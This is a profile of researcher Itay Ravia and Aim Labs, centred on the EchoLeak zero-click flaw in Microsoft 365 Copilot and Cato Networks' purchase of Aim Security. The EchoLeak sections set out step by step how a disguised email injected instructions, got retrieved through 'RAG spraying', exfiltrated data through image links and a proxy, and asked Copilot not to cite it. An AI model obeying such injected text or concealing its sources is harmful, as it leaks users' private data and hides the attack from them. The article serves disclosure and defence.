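# Itay Ravia, Head of Aim Labs at Aim Security: Career, Research and the Sale to Cato Networks

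## Who is Itay Ravia, and what is Aim Labs?

Itay Ravia is an Israeli security researcher who studies how attackers can turn artificial intelligence (AI) systems against their users. Ravia heads Cato AI Labs, the AI research team of the network security company Cato Networks. Until Cato bought the startup Aim Security in September 2025, the team was Aim's research arm, called Aim Labs, and Ravia led it there too.

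Ravia's name reached the trade press on 11 June 2025, when Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could make Copilot leak a company's internal data by sending a single email. The employee who received it did not have to click on anything, but did have to be using Copilot in the ordinary way. Ravia is the only author named on the technical write-up, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025).

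### Career before Aim

Nearly all public information about Ravia's earlier career comes from *Itay Ravia*, a short, undated paragraph on the website of Ravia's employer, Cato Networks. Cato describes Ravia as a vulnerability and AI researcher, a graduate of the Talpiot programme, a former director of research in Unit 8200 and a recipient of the Israel Defense Award. Vulnerability researchers look for software flaws that an attacker could exploit, ideally before an attacker finds them. Cato gives Ravia's favourite pastime as "breaking things to find out how to fix them". It also says Ravia has mentored newcomers to the profession and given talks on conventional vulnerability research, AI research in the life sciences, and AI agents.

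Talpiot is an Israeli military training programme. Each year it takes a small group of school leavers who are unusually able in science, puts them through a university degree in subjects such as physics, mathematics and computer science, and then posts them to research and development jobs across the defence establishment. In return, they serve much longer than ordinary conscripts. Dark Reading's *Matan Getz*, a contributor biography of Aim's chief executive, calls Talpiot an "elite leadership program", but he also went through it, so the phrase is probably a graduate's praise for his own programme.

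Unit 8200 is the signals intelligence unit of the Israeli military. It intercepts communications and works on cyber operations, and many of its veterans have founded or worked at Israeli security companies. Israel Hayom's *4 classified projects awarded Israel Defense Prize* (2021) describes it as the "top apparatus" of the Military Intelligence Directorate. It is unclear whether Ravia directed research across the whole unit or only in one department, because Cato describes him as director of research "in" the unit, not "of" it. These departments can be large. Getz guided a division of 150 engineers in the same unit, according to the biography on Dark Reading.

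The award is a Hebrew prize that goes by several English names. The reference article *Israel Defense Prize* gives "Israel Defense Award" as an alternative, and the Technion's *Prof. Eli Biham is a Member of the Israel Security Award Committee* (2022) uses "Israel Security Award". The President of Israel has presented the prize since 1958. There are usually three or four each year, one for lifetime achievement and the rest for particular contributions by individuals or units. Shoval and Yalon (2020), in *'Vision, resolve, gumption' hailed at Israel Defense Prize ceremony*, called it the country's highest honour in the field of security.

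Judging by the name, this is almost certainly the prize Cato means, which would make it the most significant item in the biography and the hardest for outsiders to check. All three projects that won in 2020 were secret. Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Defense Prize 2024 awarded for groundbreaking defense technologies* identifies the winner of the lifetime award only as "Y." of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Unit 8200 shared in the prize in 2021 and 2022, and again in 2023 for a secret project with the Shin Bet, the domestic security service (The Jewish Press, 2023). Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Defense Prize 2026 awarded to IDF, Mossad, ISA, defense industries* also lists the unit among the recipients. No public source appears to connect Ravia with any of these projects or with a particular year. Since most of the prizes go to projects, "recipient" probably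 means a member of a winning team, though Cato does not say so.

Open-web sources in English and Hebrew also appear to give no dates for Ravia's time in Talpiot or Unit 8200, and no account of when and how Ravia came to Aim. Aim's page about its people, *The AI Security Team*, has ten endorsements from security chiefs and other executives but no staff names. The talks are hard to trace because Cato gives no titles, venues or dates. The life sciences are an unexpected subject for someone with this background. They could reflect a job that the biography leaves out, or just a lecture or two, and a search for Ravia's name in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, finds nothing that would settle the question.

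Ravia's military credentials depend on the word of Cato, his employer, which sells security and has a strong incentive to present its head of research well. Nothing in the public sources contradicts Cato's account, though, and a thin record is normal for someone who did secret military work.

### Some terms

Ravia's team attacks systems built around a large language model (LLM), which learns from huge amounts of text how to reply to written input. An LLM can only produce text by itself, but it becomes an AI agent when it is connected to tools or data so that it can open files, send messages or run code. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, defines an AI agent as an AI that acts autonomously to achieve specific goals.

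Copilot also relies on retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. When an employee asks a question, the system searches the company's material for passages that look relevant and adds them to the LLM's input alongside the question. The LLM can then draw on the company's own documents as well as what it learned in training. Ravia explains that Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal web pages and Teams chat history.

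The mailbox is a problem because anyone can send an email. An LLM reads its input as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates the user's request from material the LLM is only meant to read. So an attacker can put instructions in an email or a web page, and an LLM that reads them may carry them out. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. It is "indirect" because the attacker never types anything into the assistant. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, lists prompt injection first in its top ten risks for LLM applications.

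Conventional flaws often arise because a program fails to check its input properly, and programmers can fix them by adding the check. Ravia says this is extremely hard with an LLM, because its input is free text with no fixed structure to check against. Vendors therefore add guardrails, which try to block harmful inputs, outputs or actions. Some guardrails are trained models that try to recognise injected instructions before they reach the LLM. According to Ravia, these lack good training data, because hidden instructions can come in almost any topic, tone or language and few collections of real examples exist.

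Researchers who find a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor privately and giving it time to fix the flaw before they publish. Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 and published its write-up in June, after Microsoft had finished the fix. A serious flaw normally also gets a public identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and EchoLeak's is CVE-2025-32711. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw could be on a scale from 0 to 10, regardless of whether anyone has exploited it. A score of 9 or more counts as critical.

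### The lab

Aim Security announced Aim Labs on the day it published EchoLeak. Its press release described the lab as a new vulnerability research division led by "former Google leaders and top alumni" of Unit 8200. Outsiders can confirm only part of this. The company named only one member of the lab, Ravia, and gave no headcount. Ravia's biography includes Unit 8200 but not Google, so the Google claim must refer to unnamed colleagues. The Org's *Ofir abu*, a profile on a site that compiles company charts, adds a little support for the Unit 8200 claim. It shows a former machine learning researcher from the unit joining Aim as an AI security researcher in April 2025.

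The research began before the announcement. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Goldman that the researchers found the flaw in January 2025 and that they had spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot, or working out from the outside how it operates. If those months led up to the discovery, the project began around October 2024. Gruss also mentioned earlier research on coding agents, AI agents that write and run software, in which the team ran malicious code on developers' machines. By June 2025, then, Aim already had a research team that had worked on more than one project, and the launch introduced that team to the public.

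It is less certain when Ravia's own involvement began. Gruss, not Ravia, speaks for the research in Goldman's article. Cato's copy of the EchoLeak write-up is dated 31 May 2025, which would make it the earliest dated trace of Ravia at Aim, but SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) gives the publication date as 11 June, so the May date may be that of a draft. The byline shows that Ravia had a leading role in presenting the finding, and probably in the research, but not who found what in January.

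On the lab's web page, under the headline "Zero BS AI Security Research", Aim Security set out six lines of work:

- helping Aim's customers with their hardest AI security problems;
- securing AI agents, by studying how attackers could get at them and building guardrails for them;
- looking for "zero-day" flaws, meaning flaws the vendor does not yet know about, with the aim of finding whole new classes of them;
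- threat intelligence, which includes detecting backdoors, behaviours that someone has secretly planted in a model;
- universal jailbreaks, which are wordings that get an LLM to ignore its safety rules across a wide range of requests, together with new designs for guardrails;
- building a community, by teaching companies and vendors about the threats.

The customer work and the jailbreak work overlap, since Aim described them in almost identical words. In both, the team breaks existing protections, then uses its low-level knowledge of how models work to design better ones. The most distinctive item on the list is the search for new classes of flaw. A single flaw matters mainly to the vendor and its customers, but identifying a new class helps everyone who builds similar systems know what to look for and helps guardrail designers target it more exactly. Ravia wrote up EchoLeak with that goal,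 presenting it as an example of a broader type of attack that could affect other products.

Aim also sells protections for AI systems. According to the Aim Security release, the company would use the lab's findings in the Aim Engine, the part of its product that detects attacks while an AI system is running. In the EchoLeak write-up, Ravia says that existing public guardrails do not stop this kind of attack and that Aim Labs has developed guardrails that do. Much vulnerability research comes from companies with something to sell, and this does not make the findings wrong. Microsoft accepted the EchoLeak report and changed its product because of it. Still, a competitor's claim that everyone else's defences fall short deserves more caution than its report of a specific flaw, which the vendor can test.

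Aim Security said the lab was "born out of our frustration with theoretical AI security research" and would offer practical solutions instead. The company did not say whose research it meant, but Ravia's write-up gives a better idea of the complaint. Ravia argues that earlier demonstrations either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious document or let the attacker extract only a very restricted kind of data. Ravia also wanted to show what a real attacker would do with the flaw, a step Ravia thought previous research had left out.

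This complaint is partly fair, since a vendor can more easily put off a repair when an attack works only under odd conditions. But it goes too far if it means that nobody else was doing practical work. Simon Willison (2025), an independent developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, described EchoLeak on the day of its release as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The lab's practical work also built on the kind of research it said had frustrated it. Ravia compares one of the ideas in the write-up to GCG, an academic method that uses a computer to search for strings of characters that push an LLM past its safety training.

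*Cato AI Labs*, Cato Networks' page for the renamed team, repeats the frustration with theory and all six lines of work in nearly the same words, leaving out only "Zero BS".

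## What did EchoLeak show, and what did Ravia conclude from it?

EchoLeak is the best evidence for Aim Labs' claim to do practical research. It showed that a single outside email could get past several of Microsoft's defences and make Copilot leak internal data. Ravia concluded that the flaw belonged to a new class, which the lab named "LLM scope violation", and that defenders needed guardrails designed for it. The evidence for the attack is strong, but only part of the case for a new class is convincing.

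### How the attack worked

An employee might receive a long, dull email from outside the company about office procedures and ignore it. A week later, the employee asks Copilot how to arrange a leave of absence. Copilot's search finds a passage from the email that looks relevant, but the passage also contains an instruction to put the most sensitive information available in the web address of an image. Copilot does so in its answer. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, the request sends the data to the attacker's server.

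Microsoft had four defences that could have prevented or exposed the attack, and Ravia explains how the researchers got past each one. The first was a set of classifiers that screened incoming text for injected instructions. The researchers wrote the email as if its instructions were for the employee and never mentioned AI or Copilot. Businesses send their staff instructions by email all the time, so little distinguished this one from ordinary mail. Ravia considers such an email inherently hard to detect, though not impossible.

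The attacker also needed a way to get the data out, because only employees can open Copilot. A link can carry data in its web address to the site it points to. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers before the user saw them, but the formatting language in those answers allows several ways of writing a link, and Microsoft's filter missed some of the less common ones. The attack still worked only if the employee clicked the link. The researchers then found the same gap for images, which browsers load without a click.

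The third obstacle was the content security policy, a list that a website can give the browser of places from which it may load images. The attacker's server was not on Microsoft's list, but many Microsoft services were, and some of those would fetch an outside page on request. So the browser contacted an approved Microsoft service, which passed the request on to the attacker with the data in it. The researchers first did this through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but the employee would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service worked without an invitation.

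Finally, Copilot normally cites the documents behind an answer, which could have led the employee to the strange email. But the email asked its reader not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) of George Washington University add in *EchoLeak* that the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

The gaps in the link filter and the browser policy were fairly ordinary web security mistakes that programmers know how to fix. The other two failures are harder to fix because they depend on how a model interprets normal prose.

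The attack works only if Copilot retrieves the email. Ravia did not know exactly how Copilot's search worked, so the write-up assumes a common design. In that design, a model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, which acts as a position on a map where passages with similar meanings are close together. The system places the user's question on the same map and fetches the nearest passages. A short email has only one point on the map, so few questions will land near it. But the system cuts a long email into chunks, and each chunk gets its own point.

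Ravia calls covering as much of the map as possible "RAG spraying". An attacker could send many emails or one very long one, and Aim Labs chose the long one. The researchers first considered repeating the same text with random characters added or swapped, which an LLM can still read but which moves the text on the map. In a test with an OpenAI model, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, where identical texts score 1. That was lower than the score for a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. But to place the copies well, they needed to know which model Copilot used, so they settled for a simpler method. They divided the email into sections on everyday subjects, such as onboarding, personnel questions and leave, and put the same instructions in each.

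This was enough for Copilot to retrieve the email in response to questions on various topics. Ravia gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often an ordinary question would have set off the attack. The attacker could take anything in the LLM's input at that moment, including the chat history and the documents Copilot had fetched for the question. That could be very damaging, but it would not include everything the employee had permission to open.

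### Disclosure and severity

Gruss told Goldman that Aim found and reported the flaw in January 2025, and that Microsoft tried a fix in April, then discovered further security problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* also puts the final patch in May. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June. Gruss thought five months was very long for a flaw of this kind, and said part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining the problem to them.

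Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS severity score of 9.3, which is rated critical. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which is rated high. GCVE (2025), another public vulnerability database, lists both scores with their components. Microsoft and the analysts agree that an attacker could work remotely, without an account or any action by the user, and that the loss of secrecy was severe. Only Microsoft judged that the flaw caused harm beyond the component that contained it, which CVSS calls a change of scope, and that the attacker could also tamper with data to a limited extent. Under the CVSS formula, the first judgement adds 1.1 points and the second 0.7.

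EchoLeak was mainly a failure of confidentiality rather than integrity, which in security means protection against improper changes. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, reaches this conclusion formally by comparing an AI agent with an imaginary version that does the same task but never obeys instructions in outside content. EchoLeak leaks data that the imaginary version would keep secret, but it does not produce any new kind of action, because Copilot puts images in its answers anyway. The attacker did alter Copilot's answer, so Microsoft's "low" rating for tampering is defensible, but Aim Security's page about the flaw, *EchoLeak*, is wrong to call it a "complete compromise of Copilot data integrity".

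Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected. It also said in its advisory that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Three days after publication, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also recorded no exploitation. More than a year later, Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, still classed EchoLeak as a demonstration on a real system and not as a confirmed incident. Most of these accounts probably rely on Microsoft, which ran the servers and had the best records. There is no particular reason to doubt Microsoft, but outsiders would struggle to rule out an attack that hides its source from the victim.

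Aim gave conflicting answers on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, as far as the team knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But according to Aim's page, organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Microsoft may have added this setting when it fixed the flaw, since Reddy and Gujral mention reports that its patches added such options.

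### The argument for a new term

In an LLM scope violation, as Ravia defines it, instructions from an untrusted source make an LLM use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. His argument rests on the principle of least privilege, which holds that every user and program should have only the access it needs. A stranger's email should not be able to reach a company's internal files, but Copilot can, and the attacker uses the email to exploit Copilot's access.

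Ravia compares this with a low-privilege program that uses a high-privilege one to reach protected resources. Some operating systems let an ordinary user run certain programs with an administrator's powers, for example to change a password. If such a program does whatever the user asks, the user effectively becomes an administrator. In EchoLeak, the email corresponds to the low-privilege program and the LLM to the high-privilege one.

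Ravia argues for a separate name by analogy with an older kind of flaw, the buffer overflow. This occurs when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, so the excess overwrites whatever lies next to it. A stack overflow, in Ravia's sense, is a buffer overflow in the part of memory where a program also records where to continue after finishing a subtask. An attacker who overwrites that record can take over the program. Engineers responded with "stack canaries", known values placed in front of the record. If the value has changed, the program stops. Ravia argues that having the specific term "stack overflow" was extremely important for developing this defence, and that AI security needs similarly fine distinctions.

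Yet Ravia also says that indirect prompt injection is the best existing category for EchoLeak. That term describes how the instructions get in, and "scope violation" adds what they then make the model access. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had earlier used a Word document to make Copilot act as a scammer posing as a Microsoft security product, as he recounts in *Microsoft Copilot* on his blog, Embrace The Red. That attack was an injection, but it did not need any private data.

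The distinction also gives guardrail designers a better signal to check for. Microsoft's classifiers failed because the attacker could disguise whom the instructions were for. A request for data that the email itself does not contain is harder to disguise, and Ravia considers that request the "core red flag" of the attack.

The comparison with stack canaries is less convincing. A canary works because the program can check mechanically whether one value has changed. A guardrail would have to interpret an email to decide whether it is meant to get at someone else's data. That would probably take another trained model, which attackers could also try to fool. The canary also didn't depend much on the name. Engineers had to understand which piece of memory attackers were overwriting, and they could have done so under any name.

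Ravia's definition is also too broad for a useful assistant. If a customer asks by email when an order will arrive, an employee may want Copilot to draft a reply using the company's delivery records. The customer's untrusted text then steers the LLM towards trusted data, and the employee has not approved each record. Dongol notes that useful agents let outside content influence what they do by design, for instance when they pay the amount stated on an invoice. Under Dongol's test, an invoice that also demands a second payment to someone else is an attack, because an agent that ignored injected instructions would not make that payment. Ravia's definition relies only on the phrase "explicit consent" to separate normal use from abuse.

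Computer scientists already had a name for much of the idea, too. They have long called a program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer powers tricks it into misusing its own. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends viewing prompt injection this way in *prompt injection is not sql injection*, and calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* describes the typical case as a privileged component making a request for a less-privileged attacker, which is almost exactly Ravia's comparison.

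Willison rejected the new term on the day it appeared, writing that the pattern was not new or one that "particularly warrants a specific term". Willison blamed a familiar problem, that LLMs cannot tell where their input came from, and argued that any system combining private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out will have the same weakness. Willison is right that the pattern was old, but the objection probably understates Ravia's point about what a guardrail should check.

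Others have used the term loosely. Goldman explains it as tricking a model into exposing data beyond what it has authority to handle, but Copilot did have authority to read the employee's files, and only the sender lacked it. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on attacks that exploit the memory of AI agents, adopts the term but traces the problem to an agent's inability to tell user prompts from retrieved text, which is just the cause of indirect prompt injection. Microsoft (2025) used that older term when it described its defences a month after EchoLeak. The underlying problem has remained after the patch. In December 2026, Vitaly Simonovich of Cato AI Labs reported three more zero-click attacks on Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026).

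### Was it the first zero-click attack?

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first known zero-click AI vulnerability, but taken literally, this is wrong. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) lists eleven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Google Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, in which an attacker could leak data through automatically loaded images. Rehberger described this as one of the most common security flaws in LLM applications. Microsoft had fixed the Bing Chat version in 2023, and Rehberger had already called it "zero-click image rendering".

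Microsoft 365 Copilot itself had a closer precedent. In February 2024 Rehberger reported an attack in which a malicious email made Copilot search for other emails and hide their contents in a link, which the victim then had to click. This attack went further than EchoLeak as Ravia describes it in one respect, because it could make Copilot search for more data instead of taking what was already in its input. Microsoft did not fix it until July 2024, so a five-month fix may be less unusual for Copilot than Gruss suggested. At the DEF CON security conference that August, Michael Bargury showed another way to steal data through an email to Copilot, which also needed a click (Willison, 2024).

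Further down, the EchoLeak write-up makes the narrower claim that EchoLeak is the first zero-click flaw in a widely used generative AI product that has an AI weakness at its core, does not depend on specific user behaviour and does not limit what the attacker can take. This claim is plausible. EchoLeak's advance was to combine automatic image loading with an email that Copilot would find by itself, although Rehberger had already mentioned retrieval as a possible way in.

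Another claim differs between versions of the June report. Infosecurity Magazine quoted it as calling EchoLeak "a novel practical attack on an LLM application", which is accurate, but the copy on Cato's website says "the first practical attack". Either Aim toned down a draft or somebody strengthened the text later.

In Ravia's account, the "zero-click" attack does nothing until the employee asks Copilot a question that brings up the email. Reddy and Gujral accordingly assume a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally. Goldman's account, in which Copilot scans emails in the background, gives the impression that the attack can take effect as soon as the message arrives, as zero-click attacks on phones usually can. Still, Copilot is made for answering questions, and an employee could not avoid the attack by being careful. Both official ratings list the required user interaction as "none".

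### Public statements and commercial interest

Ravia's public comment that day, in Aim Security's press release, was short and general, and the technical argument is all in the write-up. Ravia said that AI was "fundamentally re-writing the security playbook" and that EchoLeak showed how attackers could use even robust business tools for "sophisticated and automated data theft". Ravia added that threats were changing quickly and that AI security needed continuous innovation, which was "the very mission driving Aim Labs".

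Gruss told Goldman that a company deploying AI agents should be "terrified", and compared the problem to basic software design flaws that had caused 20 or 30 years of trouble. Gruss expected similar problems in other products, such as Salesforce's Agentforce and tools that use Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other applications. Gruss thought the basic flaw was that agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and that a lasting solution would require redesigning either the models, so that they separate instructions from data more reliably, or the applications around them. Ravia agreed that the design flaws were general, but the write-up emphasizes guardrails that work while the system is running.

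Aim offered such a guardrail. Ravia wrote that it could protect all AI agents and RAG applications against scope violations, but he published no detection rate, false alarm rate or comparison with other products. There is better evidence for the attack itself, which Microsoft confirmed.

The academic case study is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because Reddy and Gujral relied on public information and did not reproduce the attack. They also state that they ran no experiments, yet say the ticks in their table of defences show full coverage "in our tests". Their claim that people largely considered prompt injection theoretical before EchoLeak is hard to reconcile with Rehberger's list.

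They do, however, extend Ravia's least-privilege argument to a defense that needs no new guardrail. They point out that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used emails from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. This would make the assistant less useful, since it needs outside mail to answer some questions about internal work.

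## Why did Cato Networks buy Aim Security, and what became of the lab?

Less than three months after EchoLeak became public, Cato Networks bought Aim Security for about $350 million. Cato already inspected its customers' network traffic and wanted to inspect their use of AI in the same place. The lab continued as Cato AI Labs under Ravia, but outsiders know little about how much freedom it has.

### Aim before the sale

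Matan Getz and Adir Gruss founded Aim after serving in Unit 8200, where they worked on AI and cybersecurity. Most accounts put the founding in 2022, but SecurityWeek's *Aim Security Raises $18M to Secure Customers’ Implementation of AI Apps* puts it in 2023. In *Aim Security is joining Cato Networks!*, Getz (2025) recalls that the first software engineers arrived just as OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which fits better with the earlier year.

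The venture capital firm YL Ventures invested the first $10 million in Aim, which announced its plans in January 2024. Schreiber (2024) wrote in *Ushering in the Next Revolution*, a post on the investor's website, that Aim already had customers by then. Schreiber also wrote that almost the whole company, including both founders, reported for reserve duty when the war between Israel and Hamas began in October 2023. Most of the staff had served in elite intelligence units, and the founders had recruited through their contacts from those units. Ravia may have joined Aim the same way.

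Canaan Partners led a further round of $18 million in June 2024, which brought the total to $28 million. YL Ventures invested again, as did the founders of the cloud security company Wiz and executives from Google, Palo Alto Networks and Proofpoint. SiliconANGLE's *Cato Networks acquires Aim Security to expand AI security capabilities* (2025) gives this date. Lennon's *Cato Networks Acquires AI Security Firm Aim Security* mistakenly puts the round in June 2025, although SecurityWeek, which published the article, had reported the round four months after the January 2024 launch. The later date would wrongly suggest that investors were responding to EchoLeak, which came a year after they committed their money.

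Aim sold three main products, which Cato Networks (2025) described when it announced the purchase:

- Oversight of employees' AI use. Aim's software found out which AI tools employees were using, including "shadow AI" that their employer had not approved, and monitored what they sent and received. This could stop someone from pasting customer records into a public chatbot, for example.
- The AI Firewall, which protected a company's own AI applications and agents while they were running. It checked their exchanges with users and with other systems, and enforced the company's rules.
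- AI security posture management, which looked for unsafe settings and other weaknesses in models and agents before a company put them to use.

The security chief of Finance of America, a lender and Aim customer, told SecurityWeek that Aim covered all of the company's generative AI use, from public applications to internal projects. This is some evidence that companies found the product useful, but it doesn't show how many attacks it stopped.

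### Why Cato wanted Aim

Shlomo Kramer and Gur Shatz founded Cato in 2015. Kramer had earlier co-founded two other large security companies, Check Point and Imperva. Cato sells secure access service edge (SASE), which combines a company's networking and security in one cloud service. Wrobel, in *Israeli cyber unicorn Cato snaps up Tel Aviv AI security startup*, describes the service as a single network that connects offices, cloud systems and mobile devices to the applications people use.

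According to *Cato Networks*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, a small device in each office or an app on each laptop sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel to the nearest of more than 85 Cato sites worldwide. Software there decrypts the traffic once and runs all the security checks on it together. The traffic then continues over Cato's private network. Cato says the checks add less than 10 milliseconds.

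When an employee of such a company uses ChatGPT, the question and the answer can pass through the same software. Cato has already decrypted them, so it can add a check for AI risks without installing a separate system at the customer's office. Kramer (2025), in *Securing AI Transformation*, gave this as a main reason for the purchase and called Aim the "fastest, most credible path" to protecting customers' use of AI. Karl Soderlund, who runs Cato's sales through partners, similarly said in ChannelE2E's *AI Security Market is Moving at Exceptional Speed* that Aim's technology was mature and that buying it let Cato offer it immediately.

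The network is a good place to inspect AI use, but it does not show everything. In the EchoLeak attack, a check between the employee and Copilot could have examined the question and answer and perhaps noticed the odd image address, but it would not have seen Copilot retrieve the email on Microsoft's servers. An agent on a laptop can also read files and run programs without sending anything over the network. Cato has since tried to close part of this gap. Sencicle (2026), in *Cato Networks launches endpoint client*, reported that the company had introduced software for employees' computers because AI use was moving from the browser to desktop applications and local agents.

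Getz wrote that many companies had asked about buying Aim, but that he felt it was time to sell only after meeting Kramer. He thought Cato combined the strengths of "an aircraft carrier and a racing boat" and would help Aim carry out its plans faster. Price probably mattered too. According to CTech's *Cyber unicorn Cato acquires Aim Security for $350 million*, Akamai and Check Point also competed for Aim, and Cato won with a higher offer.

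The lab was part of Aim's appeal to Cato. Cato's announcement said that the research team underpinned Aim's product and cited EchoLeak as an example. Kramer said customers would benefit from dedicated researchers who could quickly turn their findings into protections. There is no public evidence of how much EchoLeak added to the price.

### The terms

Cato announced the deal, its first acquisition, on 3 September 2025 but did not disclose the price. CTech estimated $300 million to $350 million in cash and shares. Scheer of Reuters reported about $350 million, citing sources close to the deal, and Globes' *Cato Networks buys Israeli GenAI co Aim Security* (2025) cited an estimate of $375 million from the data company PitchBook. These figures are close, so $350 million is a reasonable working estimate.

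At that price, Cato paid 12.5 times what investors had put into Aim, and about 7% of its own valuation of $4.8 billion. CTech put Aim's staff at around 30 and Globes at 40, so the price comes to roughly $9 million to $12 million per employee. Aim's revenue does not appear to be public, which makes it hard to judge whether Cato overpaid. The price was in the middle of the range for similar deals that CTech listed:

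| Startup | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | $700 million |
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | $500 million |
| Aim Security | Cato Networks | $300–350 million |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | $250 million |
| Apex | Tenable | $100 million |

On the same day, Cato said its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, had passed $300 million. It also added $50 million from Acrew Capital to a funding round from June, bringing the round to $409 million. CTech noted that this was enough to cover the purchase. Cato hoped to list its shares on Nasdaq, and CTech reported that investors at the time wanted revenue above $300 million, along with fast growth and profits.

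### Will AI security become a standard feature?

The main doubt about the purchase is whether Cato can keep charging extra for what it bought. Sacra warns that AI security could become standard in SASE products within 12 to 18 months, before Cato can use its early start to raise prices or make customers more loyal. Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, both much larger, are building competing features.

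Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, expects the same for much of the market. In an interview with Zorz (2026) for *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, Care predicted that most posture management would become a feature of larger security products. Care also said that standalone detection of prompt injection was "on borrowed time", because network gateways and the AI companies' own guardrails would absorb it. Care compared the market to early fraud prevention, where separate tools each caught some signs of fraud until buyers wanted one system to weigh those signs and decide on each transaction. Care expects the lasting AI security products to be those that decide, while an agent is running, what it may do and on whose behalf.

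If Care is right, Aim's founders sold at a good time. The purchase could still make sense for Cato, which is one of the larger platforms that would absorb these features. Palo Alto Networks and Cisco had already bought AI security startups, and Cato might have lost customers to them without something similar. But a feature that every rival offers is more useful for keeping customers than for raising prices. Cato's annual recurring revenue had passed $415 million by July 2026, up 42% in a year, according to a headline on its website. That figure covers the whole business, so it doesn't show how much AI security contributed.

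Kramer disputes the idea that AI companies will provide the protection themselves. After a security breach involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, Kramer (2026) wrote in *The godfather of Israeli cybersecurity* that the team that builds a product is rarely the best team to secure it. Kramer sells outside protection, but EchoLeak gives the argument some support because outsiders found a serious flaw that Microsoft had missed. However, Microsoft fixed the flaw itself, which protected customers without their having to buy anything. Kramer's argument also does not address competition from other security companies.

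### What Cato built from Aim's technology

Cato brought Aim's technology into its platform in early 2026, as it had promised. On 17 March, Cato Networks (2026) launched Cato AI Security, which covers employees' use of AI tools, companies' own AI applications and autonomous agents. Customers can buy it separately or with the rest of the platform. Getz, by then Cato's vice president of AI security, presented the launch.

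Cato also announced Neural Edge, which puts Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) at its sites around the world. Checking the meaning of a conversation takes far more computing power than checking a web address against a list, and the GPUs let Cato analyze conversations without sending the traffic to another company's cloud. In SiliconANGLE's *AI is breaking the old security model, forcing SASE to evolve* (2026), an interview sponsored by Cato, a Cato executive said the company had fully integrated Aim's technology in less than six months. The launch came six and a half months after the purchase, but the engineers may have finished before the announcement.

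The product closest to the lab's research is AgentSense, which Cato Networks (2026) introduced on 17 November 2026 as a guardrail that stops an agent's harmful actions before they happen. It monitors the agent and tries to keep it from leaving its assigned task or obeying untrusted sources, according to 商傳媒's *資安業者懸賞萬美元徵求駭客破解AI防護工具* (2026), a Chinese-language news report.

This approach, like the warning sign Ravia proposed after EchoLeak, is based on what an attack tries to do rather than how an email is worded. AgentSense also belongs to the category that Care expects to last. It is unclear whether Ravia or the lab designed AgentSense, though the lab's stated jobs include building guardrails for agents.

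Cato opened a public challenge on the day of the launch, offering $10,000 to each of the first three people who could get malicious instructions past AgentSense and divert the protected agent from its task. חתן (2026) reported the offer in *שלמה קרמר מציע עשרות אלפי ד' למי שיצליחו להערים על סוכן AI*, an article in the Hebrew edition of Globes. Cato plans to improve the product using any weaknesses the contestants find. The company does not appear to have announced a winner by early December.

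The challenge lets outsiders test Cato's claims, which matters because Ravia published no detection rate for Aim's earlier guardrail. A successful attack would prove that AgentSense can fail, but a lack of winners would be weaker evidence that it works, since skilled attackers may not have spent much time on a $10,000 prize. The contest also rewards only successful attacks, so it cannot measure how often AgentSense blocks legitimate work.

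### How independent is the lab?

On the day of the sale, Getz wrote that the whole Aim team, including the researchers, was joining Cato, and that Getz would report directly to Kramer. Getz also promised that the team would keep its "independence" in supporting customers, whatever other technology those customers used. The promise did not cover what the researchers could study or publish.

The lab has kept a separate public identity, and Simonovich published ReLeak under its name in December 2026. But its boundary with the rest of Cato's research is not very clear. In February, Cato Networks (2026) listed Simonovich as a member of Cato CTRL, another Cato research team. Simonovich may have changed teams during the year, or the two teams may share people.

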